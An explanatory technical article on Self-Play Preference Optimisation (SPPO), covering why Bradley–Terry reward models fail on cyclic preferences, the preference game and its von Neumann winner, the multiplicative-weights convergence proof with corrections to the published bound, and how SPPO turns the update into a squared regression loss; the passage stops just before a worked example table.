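# Self-Play Preference Optimisation (SPPO): Training Language Models by Approximate Multiplicative Weights

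## What problem is SPPO meant to solve?

Self-Play Preference Optimisation (SPPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a second, much smaller model (PairRM, in the original experiments) compares them two at a time. Training then raises the probability of answers that win most of their comparisons and lowers the probability of those that lose. Wu, Sun and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles and Carnegie Mellon University introduced the method in May 2024 in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, and the conference version appeared at ICLR 2025. They wanted to avoid the assumption, shared by most earlier methods, that a single number can express how good an answer is.

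### Fine-tuning from comparisons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for a given prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over answers y. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as π(y | x). Fine-tuning moves probability from some answers to others.

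Developers mostly use comparisons to decide which answers a model should become more likely to give, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade one on a scale. The notation P(y ≻ y′) means the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers answer y to answer y′ for the same prompt.

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first converts the comparisons into scores. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Each answer has a score r(y), and only the difference between two scores matters:

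P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of about 2.2 gives 0.9. Developers train a reward model to produce scores that fit the comparisons, and then adjust the policy to maximise

(average reward of π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the model before this stage of training, and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π, and it is zero when the two policies agree. If a policy always gives the same answer, and the reference model assigned that answer a probability of one in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. The penalty keeps the policy near text on which the scores are likely to be reliable.

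The exact solution to this maximisation is to multiply each reference probability by e^(r(y)/β) and rescale the results so they add up to one. When β is small, the highest-scoring answer gets nearly all the probability, so the policy depends heavily on the scores.

### Three answers that no scores can rank

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. Raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.9. The table gives the probability that a rater prefers the answer in the row to the answer in the column. An answer compared with itself counts as a tie.

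| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

No Bradley–Terry scores reproduce this table. A probability of 0.9 needs a lead of log 9, about 2.2, so A must lead B by 2.2, B must lead C by 2.2, and C must lead A by 2.2. These leads add up to 6.6, but the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A always sum to zero. Weaker preferences in the same cycle are also impossible to reproduce, because any probability above one half needs a positive lead and three positive numbers cannot sum to zero.

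A reward model trained on such data gives all three responses the same score if the three pairs appear equally often. Training minimises the average of −log(predicted probability of the observed choice). For a pair with a true probability of 0.9 and a fitted lead of d, this loss equals log(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.1·d. The three leads sum to zero, so the 0.1·d terms cancel. This leaves the sum of three identical convex curves, which is smallest when all three leads are equal, and therefore zero. The same result holds if 0.9 is replaced by another probability, so a strong cycle and a barely perceptible one yield the same scores. Since the scores are equal, the best policy is the unchanged reference model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in practice, a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than guessing on cyclic preferences.

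The problem gets worse when some answers appear in the training pairs more often than others. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proved that the best Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each answer's average win rate against the mix of answers used to form the training pairs. Let A make up half of that mix, and B and C a quarter each. C, which beats A, now wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 50% and B wins 40%. The fitted scores put C on top and predict that it beats B about 70% of the time, but B actually beats C 90% of the time. A policy that maximised these scores with a small β would almost always give answer C, even though raters clearly prefer B to C.

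### Do real preferences run in cycles?

Psychologists still dispute whether people's preferences are cyclic, so the classic evidence that Wu and colleagues cite for abandoning Bradley–Terry is weaker than it looks. That evidence comes from Tversky (1969), who reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that people's choices show consistent and predictable cycles under specified experimental conditions. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reanalysed Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that unambiguous evidence of cyclic individuals was lacking. A person whose ranking varies between trials, but is consistent each time, can produce choice frequencies that look cyclic. Regenwetter and colleagues also found that the data from many of the studies designed to provoke cycles were compatible with preferences that contain none.

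The consistency of any one person matters less for language models, because the training data pool many raters. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three raters, each consistent, produce a cycle when their preferences are pooled. One ranks the answers C, A, B; another ranks them B, C, A; the third ranks them A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in the cycle, so the three probabilities cannot all exceed two thirds if every rater is consistent. The 0.9 in the example above makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but no panel of consistent raters could produce it. The three rankings show that pooled cycles are possible, but not how common they are among answers to real prompts.

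An experiment in the same paper provides more direct evidence. Munos and colleagues trained two models of 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. One was a reward model, which scored each summary alone, and the other was a preference model, which took both summaries and returned the probability that the first was better. On test data the preference model reached a peak accuracy of about 0.78, against 0.76 for the reward model. Wu and colleagues also rely on this result. A gap of two percentage points on a single task is modest, and cycles may not be the cause, since comparing two summaries directly may be easier than scoring each alone.

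Scores can mislead even when the preferences contain no cycle. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) describes raters who split evenly between two answers. A slight error in the fitted reward puts one answer ahead, and a policy that maximises the reward then gives that answer nearly every time, which leaves half the raters dissatisfied.

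Munos and colleagues add an example in which Bradley–Terry holds exactly. A weak answer has a score of 0, a middling one log 2 and a strong one log 9. Suppose the policy must give the weak answer twice as often as the strong one (a heavy KL penalty can act as such a constraint). Mixing those two earns an average score of 0.73, while the middling answer alone earns 0.69. Reward maximisation therefore picks the mixture, yet raters prefer the middling answer to it slightly more than half the time (50 times in 99). The strong answer's high score raises the mixture's average more than it raises its win rate. This argument for optimising wins directly seems stronger than the one from cycles, since it holds even if human preferences fit Bradley–Terry perfectly.

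### The preference game

The alternative is to drop the scores and work with the probability that one answer is preferred to another. The win rate of an answer y against a policy π, written P(y ≻ π), is the probability that a rater prefers y to a random answer from π. Averaging this over answers y drawn from a second policy gives that policy's win rate against π.

These win rates define a game. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is their policy's win rate against the other's. The payoffs always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum. The aim is to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, named such a policy a von Neumann winner, after the mathematician whose minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. By this theorem, the highest win rate the first player can guarantee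 equals the lowest to which the opponent can hold that player. Both players choose from the same policies, so this value must be one half.

In the three-answer example every single answer loses to another, so a policy that always gives the same answer cannot be a von Neumann winner. The equal mixture can. Against A, it draws when it gives A, wins with probability 0.1 when it gives B and wins with probability 0.9 when it gives C:

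(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.5.

The uniform policy also wins half the time against B and C, and therefore against any mixture of the three answers. No other policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. If a policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, its win rate is 0.5 + 0.4(c − b) against A, 0.5 + 0.4(a − c) against B and 0.5 + 0.4(b − a) against C. For none of these to fall below one half, c must be at least b, a at least c, and b at least a, so all three must be equal.

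Exploitability measures how far a policy is from this ideal. It is the best opponent's win rate against it, minus one half. A policy that always answers A has an exploitability of 0.4, because an opponent who always answers C wins 90% of the time. A policy that answers A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.1, while the equal mixture has an exploitability of zero.

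Users may not want a model that picks at random among three answers. Swamy and colleagues defend the mixture as fair, since it never leaves the same large group of raters consistently unhappy. That defence is reasonable when the cycle reflects real disagreement, but much weaker when the cycle comes from noise in the judging. Dudík and colleagues note that if one answer beats every other, it is the only von Neumann winner, so in that case the game gives the expected result. They also point out that adding copies of an option does not disturb the solution. Extra copies can distort a Bradley–Terry fit, as the example with extra copies of A in the training mix showed.

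### Where SPPO comes from

In 1999, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed that players can approach such an equilibrium through repeated play by using the multiplicative-weights update, which shifts weight at every round towards the actions that do well. In 2015, Schapire and colleagues defined the von Neumann winner in work on systems that learn from pairwise feedback, such as search engines that test one ranking of results against another.

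Munos and colleagues applied the game to language models in December 2023. They added a KL penalty to each player's payoff for diverging from the reference model, and used a form of reinforcement learning to train models to summarise text. They did not claim that their method beat RLHF, and said a fair comparison would need larger experiments.

In January 2024 Swamy and colleagues published Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the method closest to SPPO. Like SPPO, it uses the game without the KL penalty. They proved that a single policy can play against itself, because two copies of the same learner that start from the same policy face mirror-image problems and make the same moves. They also wrote out the multiplicative-weights update that SPPO starts from, with prompts and answers, but left applying it to language models for future work.

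The SPO experiments used standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on simulated robots and other control tasks. They also included a small problem with three options and cyclic preferences. On that problem, SPO came very close to the equilibrium mixture, while a policy that learned from a reward model typically settled on one option.

Wu and colleagues state that they developed their method independently of SPO and chose the abbreviation SPPO to distinguish the two. They object that SPO relies on reinforcement-learning algorithms that take a good deal of effort to run stably on a large language model. SPPO keeps the game and the update but replaces the reinforcement learning with a regression on sampled answers.

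## How does a multiplicative-weights update approach the equilibrium of the preference game?

Linear programming can find the equilibrium of a small preference game. A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to list them, let alone compare every pair. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, studied games like this, where the table of payoffs is unknown or too large for a linear program. Their method is repeated play with the multiplicative-weights update, which SPPO approximates in this form:

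π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t.

Here π_t is the policy at round t, and P(y ≻ π_t) is the win rate of answer y against it. The step size η sets how strongly each round favours answers with high win rates. The normaliser Z_t is the sum of π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The update applies to each prompt separately, so the formulas in this section omit the prompt.

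The update changes the relative odds of two answers only through the difference in their win rates. If the win rates are equal, the odds stay the same, and if one answer leads by 0.2, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of e^(0.2η). A very large η would put nearly all the probability on the answer with the highest win rate against π_t. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, because the update only multiplies existing probabilities.

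Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, explain the rule as a way to take advice from a panel of experts. The player trusts all of them equally at first, then shifts trust towards those who turn out to be right. They trace related methods in game theory back to the early 1950s and show that many fields discovered the same rule independently. In SPPO, the possible answers are the experts, and the starting model's probabilities replace equal trust.

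### One step on the three-answer example

In the three-answer game, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Suppose the current policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The win rate of A against this policy is

0.5 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.54.

The same calculation gives 0.38 for B and 0.58 for C. With η = 1, the update runs as follows.

| Answer | Old probability | Win rate | exp(win rate) | Old probability × exp(win rate) | New probability |
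|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.716 | 0.858 | 0.519 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.38 | 1.462 | 0.439 | 0.265 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.58 | 1.786 | 0.357 | 0.216 |

The products add up to Z = 1.654, whose logarithm is about 0.503. An answer gains probability when η times its win rate exceeds log Z, so A and C gain and B loses. C's probability grows by 8% and A's by about 4%. C gains the most because it beats A, the most common answer.

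The threshold of 0.503 is just above one half because the policy's answers have different win rates. A policy's average win rate against itself is always one half, and the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the exponents. So log Z is at least η/2, with equality only when every answer the policy can give has the same win rate.

The new policy beats the old one 50.6% of the time. An exact update always produces a policy that beats the previous one, unless all the answers tie, because it moves probability towards answers with higher win rates against that previous policy. However, the new policy is further from equilibrium as measured by exploitability, which has risen from 0.08 to 0.10. The best opponent against either policy always answers C. It beats the new policy 60% of the time, up from 58% against the old one, because the update made B, the only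 answer that beats C, less likely. The convergence theorem applies to the average of the policies over many rounds and does not guarantee an improvement in any single round.

### Why one policy can play both sides

The textbook way to solve such a game uses two players, with policies p_t and q_t at round t, who update against each other. The first player multiplies its probability of each answer y by exp(η · P(y ≻ q_t)), and the second multiplies its own by exp(η · P(y ≻ p_t)). If p_t and q_t are equal, the two factors are equal, and so are the policies in the next round. Two players who start from the same model therefore always have the same policy, and one of them is redundant.

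Swamy and colleagues prove the result by this induction, which depends on the game being symmetric, meaning that both players choose from the same answers and one table of preferences determines both payoffs. In a game between an attacker and a defender, who have different moves, the two policies would generally differ. Swamy and colleagues also prove that a preference game always has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. If p and q form an equilibrium, swapping the players gives another. In a constant-sum game, pairing a player's policy from one equilibrium with the opponent's policy from another also gives an equilibrium, so p paired with p is an equilibrium.

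The saving matters for language models because two large models take up a lot of memory, and training them against each other is often unstable. But a policy that plays against itself wins exactly half the time in every round, however bad it is. The analysis therefore can't use the policy's win rate against itself to measure progress and needs another measure.

### Regret

Regret compares a player's wins with those of the best fixed policy, chosen with hindsight. If the opponent plays μ_t at round t, the regret after T rounds is

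Regret(T) = max over π of Σ_t P(π ≻ μ_t) − Σ_t P(π_t ≻ μ_t),

where both sums run over the T rounds. A player who always answers A against an opponent who always answers C wins 10% of the time. Answer B would have won 90% of the time, so the regret grows by 0.8 each round. A learning rule has "no regret" if Regret(T)/T falls to zero as T grows, whatever the opponents do.

In self-play the opponent μ_t is π_t itself. The player's own wins then add up to T/2. The other sum simplifies too, because the average of π's win rates against T policies equals its win rate against their equal mixture. Call this mixture the averaged policy:

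π̄_T = (π_1 + π_2 + … + π_T) / T.

To sample from it, one picks a round at random and then draws an answer from that round's policy. The average is over probabilities of answers, which is different from averaging the weights of the neural networks. Dividing the regret by T now gives

Regret(T) / T = max over π of P(π ≻ π̄_T) − 1/2.

The right-hand side is the exploitability of the averaged policy, so the average regret of a policy that plays itself equals that exploitability, and any no-regret rule will drive it to zero. Swamy and colleagues state their theorem in this general form. Multiplicative weights and gradient descent are both no-regret rules.

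It is also possible to see directly why multiplicative weights should work. Multiplying together the updates from all T rounds gives

π_{T+1}(y) ∝ π_1(y) · exp(ηT · P(y ≻ π̄_T)),

where ∝ means "equal up to rescaling". The policy after T rounds is the starting model, reweighted by how well each answer does against the averaged policy. Suppose one answer kept beating the averaged policy by more than the others did. Its probability would grow exponentially relative to theirs, and it would soon dominate play. From then on it would mostly meet itself and tie, which would pull its win rate against the average back towards one half.

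### The Freund–Schapire bound

Freund and Schapire's 1996 bound on how quickly regret falls applies to a player who starts with equal probabilities on n options. Their 1999 paper, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, analyses the multiplicative-weights update with the KL divergence and gives bounds that hold for any opponent and any finite number of rounds. SPPO needs the KL form because a language model's starting probabilities are far from equal.

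Wu and colleagues restate the 1999 bound in terms of losses. For every fixed policy π,

Σ_t P(μ_t ≻ π_t) ≤ [η · Σ_t P(μ_t ≻ π) + KL(π ‖ π_1)] / (1 − e^(−η)).

The left-hand side is the player's expected number of losses over T rounds. It can exceed the losses of π because the bound multiplies those losses by η/(1 − e^(−η)), which adds about 5% when η is 0.1, and then adds a one-off term for the distance between π and the starting model. A smaller η makes this term larger, and at η = 0.1 it is about 10.5 times the KL divergence.

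The proof follows the distance KL(π ‖ π_t) from round to round. Write ℓ_t(y) = P(μ_t ≻ y) for the rate at which answer y loses, and ℓ_t(π) for the average of this rate over answers from π. Since a win rate is one minus a loss rate, multiplying by exp(η · win rate) or by exp(−η · loss rate) gives the same policy after rescaling. Using losses, the change in distance over one round is

KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π ‖ π_t) = η · ℓ_t(π) + log W_t,

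where W_t is the average of exp(−η · ℓ_t(y)) over answers from π_t. Loss rates lie between 0 and 1, and on that interval the curve e^(−ηz) lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, which is 1 − (1 − e^(−η))z. Averaging over π_t gives W_t ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−η)) · ℓ_t(π_t). Since log(1 − u) is at most −u,

KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π ‖ π_t) ≤ η · ℓ_t(π) − (1 − e^(−η)) · ℓ_t(π_t).

If the player loses clearly more often than π would have, the right-hand side is negative and the update moves the player closer to π. This cannot happen indefinitely, because a KL divergence cannot be negative. Summing the inequality over T rounds cancels the intermediate distances, and the total decrease in distance is at most the initial distance KL(π ‖ π_1). Rearranging gives the bound.

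Wu and colleagues' lemma contains a small error. It allows any sequence of opponents μ_t, but the update it refers to always uses win rates against π_t. The bound requires win rates against μ_t. In self-play, μ_t = π_t, so the error does not affect their theorem.

### From the bound to the theorem

The theorem (numbered 4.1 in the preprint and 3.1 in the conference version) assumes that every round carries out the multiplicative-weights update exactly. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the gap

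max over π of P(π ≻ π̄_T) − min over π of P(π̄_T ≻ π)

is then O(1/√T), meaning at most some constant divided by √T. The gap is twice the exploitability, because the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half by the same amount as the averaged policy's win rate falls short of it. The proof takes five steps.

1. Set the opponent μ_t to π_t in the Freund–Schapire bound. A policy ties with itself, so each term on the left is one half and the left-hand side becomes T/2.

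2. Replace the sum on the right by an average. The sum of P(π_t ≻ π) over T rounds is T · P(π̄_T ≻ π), so

 T/2 ≤ [ηT · P(π̄_T ≻ π) + KL(π ‖ π_1)] / (1 − e^(−η)).

3. Multiply both sides by (1 − e^(−η))/(ηT):

 (1 − e^(−η))/(2η) ≤ P(π̄_T ≻ π) + KL(π ‖ π_1)/(ηT).

4. This holds for every π, so choose the best opponent of the averaged policy. Let E be the exploitability of π̄_T, and L the KL divergence of this opponent from the starting model. The averaged policy beats this opponent with probability 1/2 − E, which gives

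 E ≤ 1/2 − (1 − e^(−η))/(2η) + L/(ηT).

5. For any positive η, e^(−η) is at most 1 − η + η²/2. Hence (1 − e^(−η))/(2η) is at least 1/2 − η/4, and

 E ≤ η/4 + L/(ηT).

The term η/4 is the cost of large steps, which overreact to the policy of a single round. The term L/(ηT) is the cost of the starting point, since small steps take many rounds to move away from it. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = 2√(L/T), and the bound is then

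E ≤ √(L/T).

Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. Hoeffding's lemma gives a sharper inequality for W_t, which would replace η/4 with η/8 and lower the bound to √(L/(2T)), with the same dependence on T.

The guarantee applies to the averaged policy, a qualification that later accounts sometimes omit. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) says only that SPPO converges to the equilibrium of the game. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025), which extends the update to more than two players, correctly attaches the 1/√T rate to the average. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) proves that the last policy converges to equilibrium under a different rule, an "optimistic" variant that adjusts for the latest change in win rates, if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. SPPO's theorem also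 takes the preference probabilities as given. If they come from a preference model, the equilibrium is that of the model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

### How large is L?

The best opponent can always be a single answer, because a policy's win rate is an average of the win rates of its answers and cannot exceed the highest of them. If that answer is y, then L = log(1/π_1(y)), which measures how unlikely the starting model was to give that answer.

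In the three-answer example, starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), L is at most log 5, or about 1.6. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.05 then takes 644 rounds with η = 0.1. This is a worst-case figure, and the averaged policy may reach 0.05 much sooner.

For a language model, L is larger. If the best opponent's answer has 100 tokens, and the starting model gives each of them a probability of one half, L is 100 · log 2, or about 69. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, but L grows only linearly, so the bound stays finite and computable even when there are too many answers to enumerate. L also depends on the starting model, so a good answer that the model already gives fairly often requires far fewer rounds than one it almost never gives.

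Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate for games in which one option beats every other by a fixed margin and no other pair of options has a larger margin. In these games, the error of the averaged policy shrinks roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T. However, the constant in their bound grows in proportion to the number of options, which is harmless with three answers but makes the bound useless when the options are all possible texts of 100 tokens.

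### The step size in the published proof

L depends on the averaged policy, so it is unknown before training, and η has to be chosen using an upper bound on L. Wu and colleagues use M, the largest value of |log π_1(y)| over all answers y, where π_1 is the starting model (written π_0 in their proof). M is finite because the model gives every token positive probability and the set of possible answers is finite. They then set η = M/√T.

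This choice does not lead to their final line. The term η/4 becomes M/(4√T), as they print it, but the other term becomes

M/(ηT) = M/(M√T) = 1/√T,

where they print √(M/T). Wu and colleagues left the mismatch in the conference version. With the algebra corrected, their choice gives

E ≤ (M/4 + 1)/√T.

This bound is still O(1/√T), so the theorem holds as stated, but the constant is larger than necessary. It grows linearly with M, whereas η = 2√(M/T) gives a bound of √(M/T), which grows only with the square root of M. For M = 69 the two bounds are about 18.3/√T and 8.3/√T, so the published step size requires nearly five times as many rounds for the same guarantee. The intended step size may have been η = √(M/T), which produces the printed term and a total of 1.25 · √(M/T).

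## How does SPPO turn that update into a squared loss?

Applying the multiplicative-weights update directly to a language model is impossible, because the update sets the probability of every possible answer separately. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 texts of 100 tokens. The model also computes their probabilities from its weights instead of storing them in a list, so changing the probability of one answer changes those of others. Computing the normaliser Z_t would also require a sum over all the texts, and every term in it contains a win rate that is itself an average over all the texts.

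Wu and colleagues therefore sample a few answers, work out how much the update would change the probability of each, and train the model to make those changes.

### From the update to a regression

Dividing the update by π_t(y) and taking logarithms gives

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

The left-hand side is the log-ratio of answer y, which is positive if the answer gains probability and negative if it loses some. Computing it for a single answer takes little work, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the three-answer example with η = 1, answer C had a win rate of 0.58 and log Z was 0.503. Its log-ratio is 0.58 − 0.503 = 0.077, which corresponds to the 8% rise found earlier.

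The equation holds for every answer only if π_{t+1} is the exact update. SPPO turns this condition into a loss by squaring the difference between the two sides:

Loss(π) = average of [log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − (η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t)]².

The average is over prompts and answers y drawn from π_t. Training changes π and keeps π_t fixed. Only the exact update has a loss of zero, because π_t gives every text a positive probability, so every text counts in the average.

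The answers come from π_t throughout a round, although the policy being trained moves away from it. Many reinforcement-learning methods correct for this mismatch by weighting each answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but these weights can become extreme for long texts. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proves that the regression needs no such weights, because any sampling distribution that covers all the answers leads to the same zero-loss policy.

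That result assumes that some setting of the network's weights produces the updated policy, and that the data cover every answer. Real training data contain only a handful of answers per prompt. As Zhang points out, a perfect fit on those answers would determine their probabilities and the total probability of all other answers, but not how that total is divided, so the network has to generalise from the answers it was trained on. Wu and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations of their method.

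### Estimating the win rate

SPPO estimates the win rate P(y ≻ π_t) from K sampled answers y_1, …, y_K to the same prompt:

P̂(y ≻ π_t) = [P(y ≻ y_1) + … + P(y ≻ y_K)] / K.

The preference model supplies each probability on the right. The K answers being rated also serve as the opponents, so each answer is compared with itself once and scores 0.5. This pulls every estimate towards one half. With K = 5, an answer with a true win rate of 0.9 gets an estimate of 0.82 on average. Every answer's distance from one half shrinks by a fifth, which is equivalent to using a step size of 0.8η. With K = 2, the effective step size is 0.5η.

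The estimates are also noisy. Suppose an answer has a true win rate of one half and the preference model gives every comparison a probability of 0 or 1. With K = 5, its estimated win rate has a standard deviation of 0.2, so values of 0.3 and 0.7 are common. A squared loss tolerates such noise fairly well, because the best fit to several noisy targets is their average. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows this for single comparisons recorded only as a win or a loss. Using these outcomes in place of probabilities raises the SPPO loss by the variance of the outcomes, which doesn't depend on π, so the best policy stays the same. In practice, though, a given long answer appears in the data only once, so the noise averages out only to the extent that the network treats similar answers alike.

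Wu and colleagues tested the effect of K by estimating win rates from two answers instead of five. After three rounds, the version with two answers had a length-controlled win rate of 28.26% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the version with five had 28.53%. This benchmark uses a GPT-4 model to compare answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The difference is small, even though using two answers made the estimates noisier and the effective step size smaller.

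### Replacing the normaliser

The loss still contains log Z_t. Wu and colleagues note that Z_t is the average of exp(η · win rate) over answers from π_t, so it can also be estimated by sampling. Drawing B more answers and comparing each with the K opponents takes K · B more comparisons per prompt.

An average of exponentials can be hard to estimate because it can depend almost entirely on rare, very good answers. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated how many samples a similar regression on reward scores would need. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1 (the equivalent of η = 10), a usable estimate of the normaliser requires about 10^40 samples. The problem is less severe for SPPO because win rates cannot exceed one, but its experiments used η = 1000. With that step size, if the answers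 form a strict ranking, about 95% of Z comes from the best 0.3% of answers, and a sample of five has about a 1.5% chance of including one of them.

SPPO avoids the estimate by replacing log Z_t with the constant η/2. The loss becomes

Loss(π) = average of [log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]².

The target for each answer is now η times the amount by which its estimated win rate exceeds one half. An answer should therefore keep its probability if it wins half the time against the policy, and gain probability if it wins more often. Wu and colleagues state their convergence theorem for the loss with log Z_t but train their models with the loss above.

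### The algorithm

The full procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, takes a starting model π_1, a preference model, a step size η and a number of samples K. Each round t goes as follows.

1. Draw prompts from a dataset, and sample K answers to each from the current policy π_t.
2. Use the preference model to fill in a K × K table for each prompt, with the probability that each answer beats each of the K answers.
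3. Average each row of the table to get the answer's estimated win rate.
4. Choose which answers to keep, and store each with its prompt and win rate.
5. Adjust the policy's weights to reduce the squared loss on the stored answers, measuring every log-ratio against the frozen π_t.
6. Call the result π_{t+1}, and start the next round with new answers from it.

The table has K² entries, or 25 for K = 5. Five of these compare an answer with itself and are ties. If swapping two answers turns a probability p into 1 − p, ten comparisons are enough to fill in the rest. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of K, and ten answers need 45. The simplest choice in step 4 is to keep all K answers, but Wu and colleagues kept only the best and the worst in their experiments.

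### How far is log Z from η/2?

There is an exact expression for the error. Average both sides of the log-ratio equation over answers drawn from π_t. The left-hand side becomes −KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}), by the definition of the KL divergence. On the right, the average win rate of a policy against itself is one half, which leaves η/2 − log Z_t. Hence, as Zhang shows,

log Z_t = η/2 + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}).

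A KL divergence is never negative, which agrees with the earlier finding that log Z_t is at least η/2. The constant η/2 is therefore too low whenever the exact update would change the policy, and the error grows with the size of that change.

Hoeffding's lemma, a general bound on averages of exponentials, limits the error from above. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average one half,

η/2 ≤ log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8.

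For small η, the error is close to η²/2 times the variance of the win rates, a special case of Zhang's formula for rewards in general. In the three-answer example with η = 1, the variance is 0.0064, so the formula gives an error of 0.0032. The true error is 0.0031. Hoeffding's lemma guarantees only that the error is at most 0.125, so the constant can be much more accurate than the bound suggests.

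Because the constant is too low, every target is slightly too high. If every answer in the example hit its target, the new probabilities would add up to 1.003. No policy can do that, so even the best fit must miss some targets. When the loss is minimised over all probability distributions, each answer's log-ratio falls short of its target by an amount proportional to the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. When η is small, these ratios are all close to one, so every answer falls short by nearly the same amount. Their relative odds are then almost right, and the result is close to the exact update. When η is large, the winners fall short by much more than the other answers.

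### Coin flips and strict rankings

To justify the constant, Wu and colleagues compute log Z for two extreme kinds of preference. In the first, a fair coin flip permanently decides which answer in each pair beats the other. As K grows, every answer's win rate approaches one half, and log Z approaches η/2.

In the second case the answers form a strict ranking, and the higher-ranked answer always wins. The win rates of K answers are then evenly spaced between 0 and 1. As K grows, the average of exp(η · win rate) approaches the integral of e^(ηx) from 0 to 1, so

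log Z → log((e^η − 1) / η).

This is about 0.54η for η = 1 and nearly η for very large η.

| η | η/2 | log Z for a strict ranking | Upper bound from Hoeffding's lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0500 | 0.0504 | 0.0513 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| 1000 | 500 | 993 | 125,500 |

A strict ranking gives the largest possible log Z. If a group of answers has total probability q under the policy, comparisons within the group average one half, and at best the group wins every comparison with the other answers. Its average win rate is therefore at most q/2 + (1 − q) = 1 − q/2. In a strict ranking, the top share q of answers reaches this limit for every q. The win rates are then as spread out as they can be, and spreading out values with a fixed average raises the average of their exponentials. The true log Z always lies between the two cases, and for η = 1 the constant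 η/2 is too low by at most 0.041.

Wu and colleagues chose the lower end because intransitive and irrational human preferences were part of their motivation, and they add that the constant could also be tuned for a given dataset. Their reason for choosing the lower end is weak. When coin flips decide the comparisons, every answer has a win rate of about one half, so the exact update changes nothing. Training is useful only if some answers beat the current policy more often than others, and then log Z is above η/2. Intransitive preferences don't make the win rates equal either. In the three-answer cycle they ranged from 0.38 to 0.58, because the policy gave the answers unequal probabilities. The paper also offers a better defence, which is that the constant works as a baseline for reducing variance and need not match log Z.

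QRPO, a method from Matrenok and colleagues, uses nearly the same regression, but with a constant from the other end of the range. It replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the win rates in a strict ranking, so the normaliser has the same exact formula as in that case, with η equal to one over the weight of the KL penalty. For η = 10, QRPO subtracts 7.7 where SPPO would subtract 5.

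Zhang describes how to avoid choosing a constant by treating log Z as a free number for each prompt and using the value that fits best. With several answers to a prompt, this means subtracting the group averages from the log-ratios and win rates before comparing them. A perfect fit across every possible answer gives the exact update. If SPPO keeps all K answers, its loss equals this centred loss plus the square of the average log-ratio, because the K estimated win rates average exactly one half. Using η/2 then penalises any change in the average log-probability of the sampled answers, although the exact update would lower that average.

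### Five ranked answers with η = 1000

The constant matters most at the step size Wu and colleagues used. Suppose the five answers to a prompt form a strict ranking, so that each ties with itself and beats every answer ranked below it. The estimated win rates are then 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The targets below are calculated from the paper's formulas, not measured in training. The third column uses the exact normaliser for the five samples, log Z = 900 − log 5, or about 898.4.

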